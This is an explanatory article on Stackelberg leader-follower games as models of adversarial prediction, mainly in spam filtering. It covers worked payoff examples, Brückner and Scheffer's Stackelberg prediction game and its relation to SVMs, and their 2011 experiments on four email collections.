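# Stackelberg games as a model of adversarial prediction, and why most adversarial learning research does not use game theory

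## What does it mean for an adversary to anticipate a classifier?

In an adversarial prediction problem, someone with their own interests alters the data in response to the model. Spam filtering is the standard example. An email provider trains a classifier, a program that sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, on old messages that people have labelled. Spammers find out what the classifier blocks and write their next messages accordingly. A Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, models this sequence mathematically. One player commits to a choice, and the other observes it and responds. Some researchers use these games to design classifiers that still work against people who study them, but most research on attacks against machine learning does not use them.

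Most learning algorithms assume that training examples and later examples come from the same probability distribution. If the word "free" turns up in a third of old spam and almost never in legitimate mail, the same should hold next month. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, treat this sameness as the reason a model trained on one set of data can predict another. A spammer who adapts to the filter makes the new data differ from the old. According to Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, spam senders design message templates specifically to score low with current filters, then pass them to networks of hijacked computers for sending. Credit card fraudsters similarly pick amounts and types of shop that will not set off an alert.

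Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the filter, and learning methods exist for that. They don't cover this case. As Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out, those methods let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier itself. A provider that retrains every week on fresh spam is fitting its filter to evasions of last week's filter. (Some adversaries tamper with the training data instead, an attack known as poisoning. Altering the inputs to a finished model is known as evasion, and evasion is the subject here.)

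### Two filters and one spammer

A mathematical game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players here are the learner, who chooses the predictive model, and the adversary, who alters the data. A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given the other player's action.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which need not be true in a general-sum game. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) reports that researchers have often modeled adversarial learning as zero-sum. This is convenient because the learner only has to prepare for the worst case. But Brückner and Scheffer argue that it misdescribes the people involved. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details,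 while an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms, and these goals are not exact opposites. A learner that prepares for an adversary who only wants to cause damage may therefore lose accuracy without any benefit.

A small general-sum example shows what changes when one side moves first. Suppose the learner is a provider choosing between two filters. The word filter scores a message's vocabulary, which a spammer can change easily. The costly-feature filter scores things that are expensive to fake, such as the site where the spammer's product is on sale. The spammer either disguises the wording of messages or sends them plain. Each cell below lists the learner's payoff first, then the spammer's.

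| | Spammer disguises | Spammer sends plain messages |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Costly-feature filter | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

With these assumed payoffs, the costly-feature filter is one point worse for the learner whatever the spammer does, perhaps because it misjudges more legitimate mail. Disguise lowers the learner's payoff by two points under either filter, because readers take longer to recognise the spam that gets through. It benefits the spammer against the word filter but is wasted effort against the costly-feature filter.

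If both sides choose at the same time, the word filter is the learner's better choice whatever the spammer does. It earns 2 rather than 1 against disguised messages, and 4 rather than 3 against plain ones. The spammer can work this out, so it disguises its messages. The result, (2, 1), is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing only its own choice.

Now suppose the learner moves first and the spammer sees its choice. We can solve this game by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. If the learner installs the word filter, the spammer's best response is to disguise its messages, and the learner gets 2. If the learner installs the costly-feature filter, the spammer's best response is to send plain messages, and the learner gets 3. The learner should therefore install the costly-feature filter, even though its payoff is lower in every column. This commitment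 and the spammer's response form the Stackelberg equilibrium. The learner gains a point by moving first, and the spammer loses nothing.

The game comes from Conitzer (2016), *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, with one point added to each of the leader's payoffs, which affects nobody's choices. According to Conitzer, the result holds only if the commitment is binding and the follower sees it. An announcement isn't enough, because once the spammer has settled on plain messages, the learner would earn 4 instead of 3 by quietly switching back to the word filter. A spammer who expects the switch will disguise messages from the start, which returns the payoffs to (2, 1).

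Real filters meet the visibility condition more clearly than the condition that the provider's choice be binding. A provider does not publish its filter, but Zhou and colleagues describe how spammers can send a small set of carefully made messages, see which ones get through, and make an educated guess at where the boundary lies. The provider is committed to its current filter only until it can train and release a new one, so the commitment is weak if it can do that overnight.

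The advantage also depends on the general-sum payoffs. Conitzer notes that in a zero-sum game between two players who may randomise, the leader's optimal commitments are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies, so moving first gives no advantage. A leader who cannot randomise may do worse than in simultaneous play, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who shows their hand first can always be beaten. The learner in the filter game can gain because the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed. Going from (2, 1) to (3, 1) raises the learner's payoff without lowering the spammer's.

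### When the spammer is indifferent

The learner can do better still with a mixed strategy, one that picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities. Say the provider checks each message with the word filter with probability *p*, and with the costly-feature filter otherwise. The spammer knows *p* but not which filter a given message will meet. Disguise now earns the spammer *p* on average, and plain messages earn 1 − *p*, so the spammer sends plain messages as long as *p* is below one half. The learner meanwhile earns 3 + *p*. At *p* = 0.49 that is 3.49, more than either filter yields alone. (The randomness has to outlast the commitment. If the provider tosses a coin once and installs the winner for all to see, the spammer simply responds to the winner.)

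At exactly one half, disguised and plain messages are equally good for the spammer, so the model needs a rule for breaking ties. Under the optimistic rule, the follower picks the best response that the leader prefers, and the learner earns 3.5. This outcome is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the pessimistic rule, which gives the weak version, the follower picks the best response that the leader likes least, and the learner earns 1.5. The pessimistic game has no best commitment, because the learner's payoff keeps rising as the commitment approaches one half from below (0.49, 0.499, 0.4999) but drops to 1.5 at one half. The same problem can arise in other games. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that an optimistic equilibrium exists in games whose players care about risk as well as average payoff, and gives a counterexample showing that a pessimistic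 one need not exist.

According to *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), the optimistic rule is the more common one in bilevel optimisation, the study of optimisation problems whose constraints include the solution of a second optimisation problem. The rule sounds odd for spammers, who have no reason to break ties in a provider's favour. The usual defence is that the leader can move slightly away from the tie, so that the follower strictly prefers the response that is better for the leader. In almost all finite games, this gets the leader as close as desired to the optimistic payoff.

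Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show why that defence is weaker than it looks. They prove that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the optimal commitment is, with probability one, unique and either pure or mixed. If it is a single action, the follower has only one best response. If it is a mixture, the follower has another, equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. The optimal commitment in the filter game is a mixture. Backing off to 0.49 helps only against a spammer who calculates exactly. Disguise at that point lowers the spammer's payoff by only 0.02 but the learner's by 2, so a slightly careless spammer does nearly as much damage as a hostile one. Committing to the costly-feature filter alone gives the learner a lower theoretical payoff, but disguise then lowers the spammer's payoff by a whole point.

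In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game, the learner moves first and the adversary then transforms the data. They make the pessimistic assumption that an adversary with several best responses will choose the one that is worst for the learner, so the learner minimises its objective under that response.

### From two firms to a spam filter

The leader-follower model is older than game theory as a discipline. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published it in 1934, in a book that appeared in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). It describes a duopoly, a market with two sellers, each of whom decides how much to produce. Suppose production is free and the price equals 12 minus the total quantity. If the firms choose at the same time, as in Cournot's older model, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm can commit first, it chooses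 its quantity by working out how its rival will respond. The rival's best response to a quantity *q* is (12 − *q*)/2, so the leader earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is largest at *q* = 6. The follower then makes 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

Here too, the leader would gain by breaking its commitment. With the follower's output fixed at 3 units, cutting its own from 6 to 4.5 would raise its profit to 20.25. The commitment is credible only because the leader cannot cut back. The model also doesn't determine which firm leads. If both try, the result is what the chapter *Stackelberg* in *Disequilibrium Economics* calls economic warfare. In the example above, each firm would make 6 units and the price would drop to zero. The order of moves is more natural in spam filtering, because a filter has to exist before anyone can evade it.

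A similar idea reached classifiers seventy years later. Dalvi and colleagues described classification as a game between a learner and an adversary, each with its own costs, and knew of no earlier systematic approach. The learner gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, and measuring a message's features may also carry a cost. The adversary, which can alter only its own messages, gains when spam passes as legitimate and incurs a transformation cost for each feature it changes.

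They considered looking for a Nash equilibrium but decided against it, partly because there are too many possible classifiers. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2^*n* possible messages, and a classifier can label each one either way, so five features allow about four billion classifiers. They also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic here. Instead they worked through a single round of moves.

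First the learner trains an ordinary filter on unaltered data, as if no adversary existed. The filter is naive Bayes, which was the usual method for spam at the time. It treats each word as separate evidence. Each word adds the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks a message when the sum passes a threshold.

The adversary then moves, knowing the filter completely. Each possible change to a message lowers the sum by a known amount but also reduces the adversary's gain. The adversary looks for the set of changes that brings the sum down to the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them if that loss is less than the delivered message is worth. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but rounding the contributions to the sum makes it quick enough to solve.

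Finally, the learner responds by finding, for each incoming message, the original spam messages that the adversary would have turned into it and adding up their probabilities. It uses this total to replace its old estimate of how likely spam is to look like that message. A bland message containing exactly the words a spammer would add now counts as suspicious.

The test used Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The adversary could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a dictionary database. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter let through when blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as heavily as missing a spam message.

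| Spammer's changes | Naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary naive Bayes filter. The adversary-aware filter countered that attack completely and the synonym attack mostly. It blocked at most one legitimate message in any of the three scenarios, whereas naive Bayes blocked two on the unaltered mail.

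These are large effects, but the test favored the learner. The simulated spammer attacked the naive filter, with exactly the costs and method the learner had assumed, and never got to respond to the improved filter. The low number of false alarms also has a drawback. If a message looks like blatant spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the learner's formula implies that no spammer sent it, and the filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues mention the benefit, that some legitimate mail escapes blocking, but the same reasoning would let through spam from a spammer who skipped the disguise.

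They did let the game continue. After every round, the spammer fit a new naive Bayes model to the filter's decisions and attacked that model. In the added-words scenario, play never settled, and the learner's payoff oscillated between two values. Once spammers added words typical of legitimate email, those words became common in spam and were no longer evidence that a message was legitimate. Spammers then stopped using them, the words became evidence of legitimate email again, and the cycle repeated.

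Later surveys disagree about what kind of game the 2004 paper describes. Zhou and colleagues list it among the simultaneous games, and Dasgupta and Collins write that both players use Nash equilibrium strategies. Neither description fits well, because the players move in turn and the paper leaves open whether equilibria exist in the general game. It is not quite a Stackelberg game either. The first filter is naive, so nobody chose it with the spammer's response in mind, and the second filter responds to an attack that has already happened. By contrast, the learner in the two-filter example gives up a point of accuracy in advance so that disguise is no longer worth the effort.

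The 2004 model also assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called that assumption unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could learn by sending queries. On spam data, their attacker needed a few thousand queries to find disguises whose cost to the attacker was at most about 17% above the minimum.

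## How does the Stackelberg prediction game choose a classifier?

In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game (SPG), the learner looks for a filter that still works after spammers have seen it and adapted to it. For each candidate filter, the learner works out how senders would rewrite the training emails in response, and judges the filter on the rewritten versions. It then picks the filter that does best. In the 2004 model, by contrast, the learner worked out an attack on its old filter and then repaired it.

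### What each side pays

The learner has *n* old messages, each with a label *y* that is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A feature map φ turns a message *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), for example one number per word. The filter uses a list of weights *w*, one for each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score *w*·φ(*x*), and blocks the message if the score is positive. The cut-off is fixed at zero.

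The learner would like to minimise its errors on next month's mail, which doesn't exist yet. As a stand-in, Brückner and Scheffer take each training message *i* and move it from φ(*xᵢ*) to a new point *uᵢ*, where the senders' changes would put it. The learner's cost is then

Σ *cᵢ* L(*w*·*uᵢ*, *yᵢ*) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

The loss L measures how bad a score is for a message with that label. The factors *cᵢ* add up to one and let some errors count more than others, since losing a business email may hurt a provider more than letting one piece of spam through. The last term penalises the sum of the squared weights, ‖*w*‖², as many ordinary training methods do to avoid fitting the quirks of a small sample. The adversary's cost has the same shape:

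Σ *aᵢ* A(*w*·*uᵢ*, *yᵢ*) + (ρ/2*n*) Σ ‖*uᵢ* − φ(*xᵢ*)‖²

Here A is the sender's loss from a given score, the *aᵢ* are the sender's own weighting factors, and the second sum is the transformation cost. This cost grows with the square of the distance between the old and new features, so doubling the distance quadruples it. The number ρ sets how heavily it counts. It is low for a spammer who can reword freely and high for one whose message stops selling anything once the wording changes.

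The model treats all senders, including honest ones, as a single adversary. In *Prediction Games*, the doctoral thesis that expands on the paper, Brückner (2012) justifies this by arguing that senders aren't in conflict with one another. They all want their mail delivered, including newsletter publishers, who lose out when a filter blocks their newsletters. For a given filter, the adversary minimizes a sum with a separate term for each message, so one sender in charge of all *n* messages would alter each of them exactly as *n* independent senders would. The model does require all senders to share one kind of loss and the same value of ρ.

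Brückner also treats each release of a filter as a separate game, even though providers and spammers meet repeatedly. Spammers want a profit from each campaign, and a provider can't let its filter fail this month to get a better one next year. This approach leaves out a spammer who sacrifices a campaign to find out how the filter works.

### An optimisation problem inside another

Once the learner has chosen *w*, the adversary picks the altered messages that minimise its own cost. There may be several equally good choices, so call the whole set R(*w*). The learner's problem is

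minimise over *w* the largest learner's cost among the responses in R(*w*)

This is a bilevel problem, and "largest" is the pessimistic rule for breaking ties. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) note in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* that the optimistic rule may be reasonable in some models of poisoning, where the attacker leads and the follower fits a classifier with no hostile intent.

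Bilevel problems are hard even when every function in them is linear. Much of the difficulty comes from limits on the follower's actions. If a word count cannot fall below zero, the spammer's best response may change smoothly with *w* until it reaches that limit, which leaves a kink in the learner's objective function. Most of the efficient optimisation methods need smooth functions. Brückner and Scheffer's main theorem describes a case with no kinks.

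### One number per message

For a single message and a fixed filter, the adversary chooses the point *u* that minimises *a*A(*w*·*u*, *y*) + (ρ/2*n*)‖*u* − φ(*x*)‖². The filter affects this objective only through the score *w*·*u*. Any part of the move at right angles to the weight vector *w* leaves the score unchanged but increases the second term, so a rational adversary moves the message only along *w*, forwards or backwards.

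How far it goes follows from calculus. At the lowest point of a smooth function the gradient is zero, which here means

*a*A′(*w*·*u*, *y*) *w* + (ρ/*n*)(*u* − φ(*x*)) = 0

where A′ is the slope of the adversary's loss with respect to the score. Rearranging gives

*u* = φ(*x*) + τ*w*, with τ = −(*na*/ρ) A′(*w*·*u*, *y*)

If a higher score hurts the sender, A′ is positive, τ is negative, and the message moves in the direction opposite to the weights. The adversary keeps moving it until another small step would bring as much loss as gain.

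The formula for τ still contains *u*. But the new score is *w*·*u* = *w*·φ(*x*) + τ‖*w*‖², so substituting it leaves one equation in one unknown:

τ + (*na*/ρ) A′(*w*·φ(*x*) + τ‖*w*‖², *y*) = 0

When A is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as the score rises, the left-hand side always increases with τ, so the equation has exactly one solution. The value of τ determines the message's new score, and the learner's loss depends on the altered message only through that score.

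The whole game therefore becomes a single problem. The learner chooses *w* and the numbers τ₁ to τ*ₙ* together to minimise

Σ *cᵢ* L(*w*·φ(*xᵢ*) + τ*ᵢ*‖*w*‖², *yᵢ*) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

subject to the equation above for every message. The equations force each τ*ᵢ* to be the adversary's true best response, so the learner cannot pick responses that suit it. For 400 training emails and 541,713 word features, which is the vocabulary of one collection that Brückner and Scheffer used, the description of the adversary's move shrinks from over 216 million numbers to 400.

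The learner doesn't need an explicit list of features. The new problem uses features only in the scores and ‖*w*‖², and the learner can calculate both from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two messages are. It then gets its filter without working out what the disguised emails would look like.

The single problem is still not convex. The product τ*ᵢ*‖*w*‖² and the equations can produce several local minima, and a solver may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Brückner and Scheffer use sequential quadratic programming, which starts from a guess, replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, solves the resulting problem, and repeats from the new point. As Brückner explains, this amounts to applying Newton's method to the conditions that any smooth constrained optimum must satisfy. It guarantees a point that meets those conditions, but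 not the best filter overall. Later work, including *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), guarantees a global optimum for the version with squared losses.

### What the assumptions buy

The sum of the convex loss and the squared distance has a single lowest point, so the adversary has exactly one best response in feature space. Several emails may share that point (word counts ignore word order, for instance), but they all get the same score, so it makes no difference to the learner which one arrives. The pessimistic rule therefore has no ties to break, as Benfield and colleagues observe. Brückner defines Stackelberg equilibrium in general with the optimistic rule and then uses the pessimistic one for the SPG, but the two rules give the same filter under the theorem's assumptions.

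Smoothness lets us express the condition that the adversary responds optimally as an equation. The solver requires more smoothness than the theorem does. L must be twice continuously differentiable, and A must be three times continuously differentiable because the constraints already contain its first derivative.

The remaining assumption is that the feature space is unrestricted, so that every point in it corresponds to some possible message. This removes the limits that cause kinks, but it fits email worse than the other assumptions do. Brückner and Scheffer represent emails by whether each word is present or absent, then combine those entries into new features with principal component analysis. A finite vocabulary gives a finite number of such emails, so they can't fill a continuous space under any feature map. The theorem allows the adversary changes that are impossible in a real email,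 such as deleting three tenths of a word, so the response it calculates only approximates what a spammer could send. Brückner's thesis accordingly calls the theorem's problem a relaxed version of the original.

Benfield and colleagues drop the convexity and uniqueness assumptions. Their adversary generates new messages instead of modifying existing ones. It chooses the parameters of a probability distribution and draws messages from it, using a smooth approximation to present-or-absent features. They show that this adversary can have several best responses and that its cost function isn't convex. Their example of two best responses is weaker than it seems, because the two sets of parameters generate identical data. The learner would therefore be indifferent between them, just as it is between emails with the same word counts. Their solver looks for points that meet necessary conditions for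 an optimum, but these points aren't guaranteed to be optimal. Their model represents the data more realistically but loses the clean characterisation of the adversary's response.

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) raises a separate objection to the squared distance. Modern text features often come from language models, where the angle between two feature lists is a more natural measure of similarity than the distance between them. The SPG's solution method can't use the angle-based measure because that measure isn't convex. In the paper's example, a spammer rewrites a warning that an account "has been compromised" to say that it "is in danger". The new text evades the filter and has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. A string of random letters evades the filter even better, but its similarity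 is only 0.735. An adversary with no restriction on its changes would send the random letters, even though they are useless as spam, so the paper's model requires the similarity to stay above a threshold such as 0.9. The SPG is less exposed to this problem than an unrestricted model because it penalizes distance, but it may penalize the wrong changes most heavily.

### A sender who wants a low score

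Brückner and Scheffer work out the game for three adversary losses. The simplest is linear, with A equal to the score whatever the label. This suits a sender who wants messages delivered and expects delivery to become less likely as the score rises. The slope is 1 everywhere, so there is no equation to solve. If all messages matter equally to the adversary, each *aᵢ* is 1/*n* and every τ is −1/ρ. Every message then moves by −*w*/ρ, which lowers its score by ‖*w*‖²/ρ.

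Suppose the filter uses a single feature, which measures how much a message reads like an advertisement, and suppose that its value for a typical spam message is 0.5 and ρ is 8. If the filter gives this feature weight *w*, the spammer changes the value to 0.5 − *w*/8, and the message's score becomes 0.5*w* − *w*²/8.

| Weight | Score before the response | Spam moves to | Score after the response |
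|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.25 | −1.5 |

On the old data, a larger weight always looks better. After the spammer responds, the score peaks at *w* = 2 and falls to the cut-off at *w* = 4. Beyond that, the score is negative and the spam gets through.

The reason is that the weight is also the spammer's reward for changing the message. Each unit of movement lowers the score by *w*, while the marginal penalty is ρ times the distance already moved, so the spammer stops at a distance of *w*/ρ, where the two are equal. Doubling the weight doubles the original score, but it also doubles both the distance moved and the drop in score per unit, so the total drop quadruples. With many features, this favours spreading the weight across them. If two words always appear together in spam, a weight of 2 on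 one of them and a weight of 1 on both give the same score of 2. But ‖*w*‖² is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the score falls by 0.5 for the concentrated filter and 0.25 for the spread one.

The example also shows how leading differs from retraining. Suppose the provider starts at *w* = 2 and collects the disguised spam, now at 0.25. The provider needs a weight of 4 to bring the spam's score back up to 1. Spammers respond by moving their messages to zero, where no weight can produce a positive score. The provider treated the disguised messages as fixed, although they were a response to its own filter. A leader anticipates that the messages will move again, and stays at 2.

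In this example, filters with weights 2 and 4 make the same decisions, because both block every message whose feature is above zero. A spammer who cared only about getting past the filter would move to just below zero in both cases. The larger weight leads to more evasion only because the linear loss falls with every reduction in the score, including reductions that don't change whether the message arrives. This loss is reasonable if the score stands for a probability of being blocked, but less so if the filter has a sharp cut-off that the spammer knows.

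### How the linear game turns into a familiar classifier

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to leave a wide gap, or margin, between the two classes. Training usually uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *yz*), which is zero when a message's score *z* is on the correct side of the cut-off by at least 1. If the learner uses this loss in the linear game, and the response lowers each score by κ = ‖*w*‖²/ρ, then spam needs a score of at least 1 + κ before the response to avoid any loss, and legitimate mail needs a score of at most −(1 − κ). At *w* = 2 in the example, κ is 0.5, so spam would need a score of 1.5, but its score is only 1.

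Brückner and Scheffer recognised these conditions as those of the SVM with uneven margins, and showed that the two methods are equivalent for suitable parameters. If changing a message carries an extremely large penalty, κ goes to zero and the result is an ordinary SVM. The only real difference from the SVM with uneven margins is that its margins are constants, while κ grows with the weights.

In *The SVM With Uneven Margins And Chinese Document Categorisation*, Li and Shawe-Taylor wanted to sort news stories into categories with very few examples, and did not consider an adversary. On the 30 smallest categories of a standard Reuters collection, the ordinary SVM had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.000, and the SVM with uneven margins reached 0.484. They also proved that when a classifier has an adjustable threshold, uneven margins only shift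 that threshold and change the classifier's scale, and the change of scale doesn't affect any decision.

Their result implies that the adversary in the linear game achieves nothing if the factors *aᵢ* are equal and the learner may move its cut-off freely, which Brückner and Scheffer's formula doesn't allow. The response lowers every score by the same amount, for spam and legitimate mail alike, so the learner can lower its cut-off by that amount and classify the disguised messages exactly as well as it classified the originals. The solution is then an ordinary SVM with a stricter threshold.

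So the trade-off in the table comes partly from the fixed cut-off. Even with a movable threshold, though, the trade-off returns if only spammers react. If a legitimate message stays at −0.5, the gap between the two scores after the spammer's response is *w* − *w*²/8, which is widest at *w* = 4 and shrinks beyond that, wherever the learner puts its threshold. How much a linear-loss adversary can hurt the learner therefore depends heavily on whether honest senders change their mail too.

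Legitimate mail also makes the linear game non-convex. The fall in score adds ‖*w*‖²/ρ to the hinge loss on spam, which keeps that loss convex, but it subtracts the same amount from the loss on legitimate mail, which makes that loss non-convex. A large enough penalty λ on the weights makes the overall problem convex again.

### A sender who stops caring once the score is low

The logistic loss, A = log(1 + *eᶻ*), is close to the linear loss for high scores but flattens towards zero for low ones. Its slope, 1/(1 + *e*⁻*ᶻ*), rises from 0 to 1 as the score increases, so a sender whose message already scores far below the filter's threshold has almost no reason to change it.

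This fits honest senders much better. With the same numbers as before (*w* = 2, ρ = 8 and equal factors), spam at 0.5 moves by about 0.17 and legitimate mail at −0.5 by about 0.06, whereas both moved by 0.25 under the linear loss. The classifier can also use a larger weight before the spammer's response brings the score down to zero. That happens at *w* = 8, twice the weight under the linear loss, because the sender of a message at the cut-off has only half as much incentive to keep moving it as under the linear loss.

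The logistic loss meets all the theorem's conditions on A and is smooth enough for the solver. But each τ now depends on the message's own score after the response, so the learner has to solve for *w* and all the τ*ᵢ* together. Brückner and Scheffer did this with Ipopt, a standard interior-point solver for large smooth problems, which keeps its trial solutions strictly inside any limits on the variables until it converges. In the spam tests of all three versions, they used a logistic loss for the learner too, because the hinge loss has a corner and the theory behind the solver covers only smooth functions.

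### An adversary who wants the learner to fail

In the worst-case version, the adversary's loss is the negative of the learner's, A = −L, and the two sides weight messages equally. This game is close to zero-sum, but Brückner notes that it is exactly zero-sum only if λ and ρ are both zero. Otherwise each side has its own penalty, which the other doesn't gain from.

The theorem doesn't apply here. If L is convex, −L isn't, except in the useless case where both are straight lines, so a zero gradient no longer identifies the adversary's best response. Suppose the learner uses the hinge loss with *w* = 2 and ρ = 8, and a spam message sits at 0.6. Its score is 1.2, so the learner's loss is zero and stays zero for small changes, which means that leaving the message at 0.6 satisfies the zero-gradient condition. But moving it by 0.25 raises the learner's loss to 0.3 at a transformation cost of 0.25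 (leaving out the common factor 1/*n*), so the adversary has a better response that the equation for τ would miss.

Brückner and Scheffer instead return to the original bilevel problem. The adversary now tries to increase the same loss that the learner tries to reduce, so the problem splits into a separate maximisation for each message, of the learner's loss minus a penalty for changing the message. They then replace the penalty with a limit on how far the message can move. If the learner uses the hinge loss, the result is a version of the SVM for invariances.

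Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, designed that method for changes to an input that shouldn't affect its label, such as rotating a handwritten digit slightly or writing "V1agra" for "Viagra". Their learner minimises its loss under the worst allowed change to each training example. In their spam experiment, the adversary could scale the counts of a limited number of words up or down within set bounds. There are too many possible choices of words to enumerate, but the worst one is easy to compute. For any fixed change, the loss is convex in the classifier's weights, so the worst-case loss, as a maximum of convex functions, is convex too. The version of the SPG that violates the theorem's conditions can therefore give the learner an easier problem than the versions that satisfy them, provided the allowed changes don't depend on the weights.

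For a given filter, a suitable limit on movement produces the same response as a cost, but the limit that matches a given cost changes with the filter. If spam in the one-feature example can move at most 0.25 whatever the filter, its score after the response is 0.25*w*, which keeps rising with the weight. The peak at *w* = 2 disappears because larger weights no longer lead to more evasion. A learner who replaces the cost with a fixed limit assumes that spammers can move spam equally far against every filter, however much they stand to gain.

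### Why not prepare for the worst, or play Nash?

Brückner and Scheffer's objection to worst-case models applies most clearly to legitimate mail. An adversary who gains from every error by the learner wants legitimate messages blocked. At *w* = 2 in the one-feature example, this adversary moves a legitimate message from −0.5 to −0.25, towards the spam, even though a real sender would want it delivered. Under the linear and logistic losses, the message moves away from the spam.

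According to Brückner, a minimax learner prepares for the most damaging action available to the adversary, while an SPG learner prepares only for the most damaging of the adversary's best responses. For the same set of possible actions, a filter's worst case under the SPG is never worse than under minimax, and is often better. But any gain in accuracy depends on the adversary minimising the cost function the learner assumed. The minimax guarantee covers any change within the limits, including changes by spammers who are careless, malicious or pursuing a goal the learner didn't anticipate.

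Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions under which playing a Nash equilibrium makes sense for the learner: the adversary must also play its equilibrium strategy, there must be only one equilibrium, and the adversary must know nothing about the filter before acting. If there are two equilibria and each side aims for a different one, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for either side. A spammer who sends test messages learns about the filter, which violates the third condition.

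The SPG avoids these problems by letting the adversary see everything. There may be several Stackelberg equilibria, but all are equally good for the learner, so it can pick any of them. Brückner's example of a good fit is a security company that releases a spam filter to its customers at regular intervals and is committed to each release until the next.

The two models also differ in what each player has to know. In the Nash game, each side has to know the other's objective to predict its move. In the SPG, the spammer has to know only its own objective and the filter's weights. Only the learner has to predict the other side's response, so it must know the spammer's loss A, the factors *aᵢ* and the parameter ρ before it has seen any response to the new filter.

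## Did classifiers trained this way filter spam better?

Classifiers trained this way were mostly better at filtering mail that arrived months or years after the training mail. Brückner and Scheffer tested their game on four email collections, and the version with the logistic loss beat ordinary filters far more often than it lost to them. But no spammer saw the filters in the test, so the experiment is weaker evidence about anticipating an adversary than it first appears.

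### The 2011 experiment

The largest collection holds 169,612 emails from an email provider, dated June 2007 to April 2010. Another has 128,117 messages from 1999 to 2006, with legitimate mail from public mailing lists and spam from a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. A third has 108,178 messages from the researchers' own mail, including newsletters, from 2005 to 2010. The smallest is TREC 2007, a public test corpus of 75,496 emails from about three months of that year.

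In each collection, Brückner and Scheffer reserved the 4,000 oldest emails for training. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from these, trained seven filters on them, and repeated the draw 20 times. They split the remaining mail into 20 chronological blocks and scored every filter on every block by its F-measure, which is the F1 score with spam as the positive class. The seven filters were an ordinary SVM, logistic regression, the SVM for invariances, a Nash version of logistic regression in which both sides move at once, and the Stackelberg game with each of its three adversary losses.

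Twenty blocks in each of four collections give 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. A filter won a comparison when its F-measure was significantly higher at the 5% level. The table gives the logistic-loss game's record and the counts from a rerun in Brückner's thesis a year later.

| Opponent | Wins:losses, 2011 | No significant difference, 2011 | Wins:losses, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69:6 | 5 | 63:5 |
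| Logistic regression | 57:5 | 18 | 68:5 |
| SVM for invariances | 30:18 | 32 | 56:1 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16:14 | 50 | not included |
| Game with worst-case loss | 48:9 | 23 | 48:9 |
| Game with linear loss | 23:10 | 47 | 23:10 |

These counts are less decisive than they look. The same 20 trained versions of each filter are tested on every block of a collection, and neighbouring blocks contain similar spam, so the 80 comparisons are far from independent. A win can also be by a tiny margin. Among the ordinary filters, logistic regression beat the SVM 44:6 in 2011 but lost to it 2:40 in 2012, so their results evidently depend a good deal on details of the set-up. The logistic-loss game still beat both of them comfortably each time.

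The Stackelberg and Nash filters nearly tied, which is harder to explain if the Stackelberg filter's advantage over ordinary filters came from preparing for spammers who study the filter. The Nash model assumes that spammers have not seen the filter, so the Stackelberg version should then have done better than the Nash version. In the thesis, a Nash version of the SVM beat the ordinary SVM 65:2 and logistic regression 71:2, about as good as the Stackelberg record against the same opponents.

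On TREC 2007, most of the methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the short period the data covers, during which the mail probably changed very little.

The advantage also shrinks as the training set grows. In tests on the provider's mail with 50 to 3,200 training emails, the linear and logistic games did significantly better than the ordinary filters, especially with few emails. But a provider with 169,612 messages has no reason to train on only 400 of them, so the games helped most with training sets smaller than a provider would use. More old mail also contains no information about how spammers will react to a filter that doesn't exist yet. The shrinking advantage therefore suggests that part of the gain at 400 messages came from something other than anticipating spammers, such as less overfitting to a small sample.

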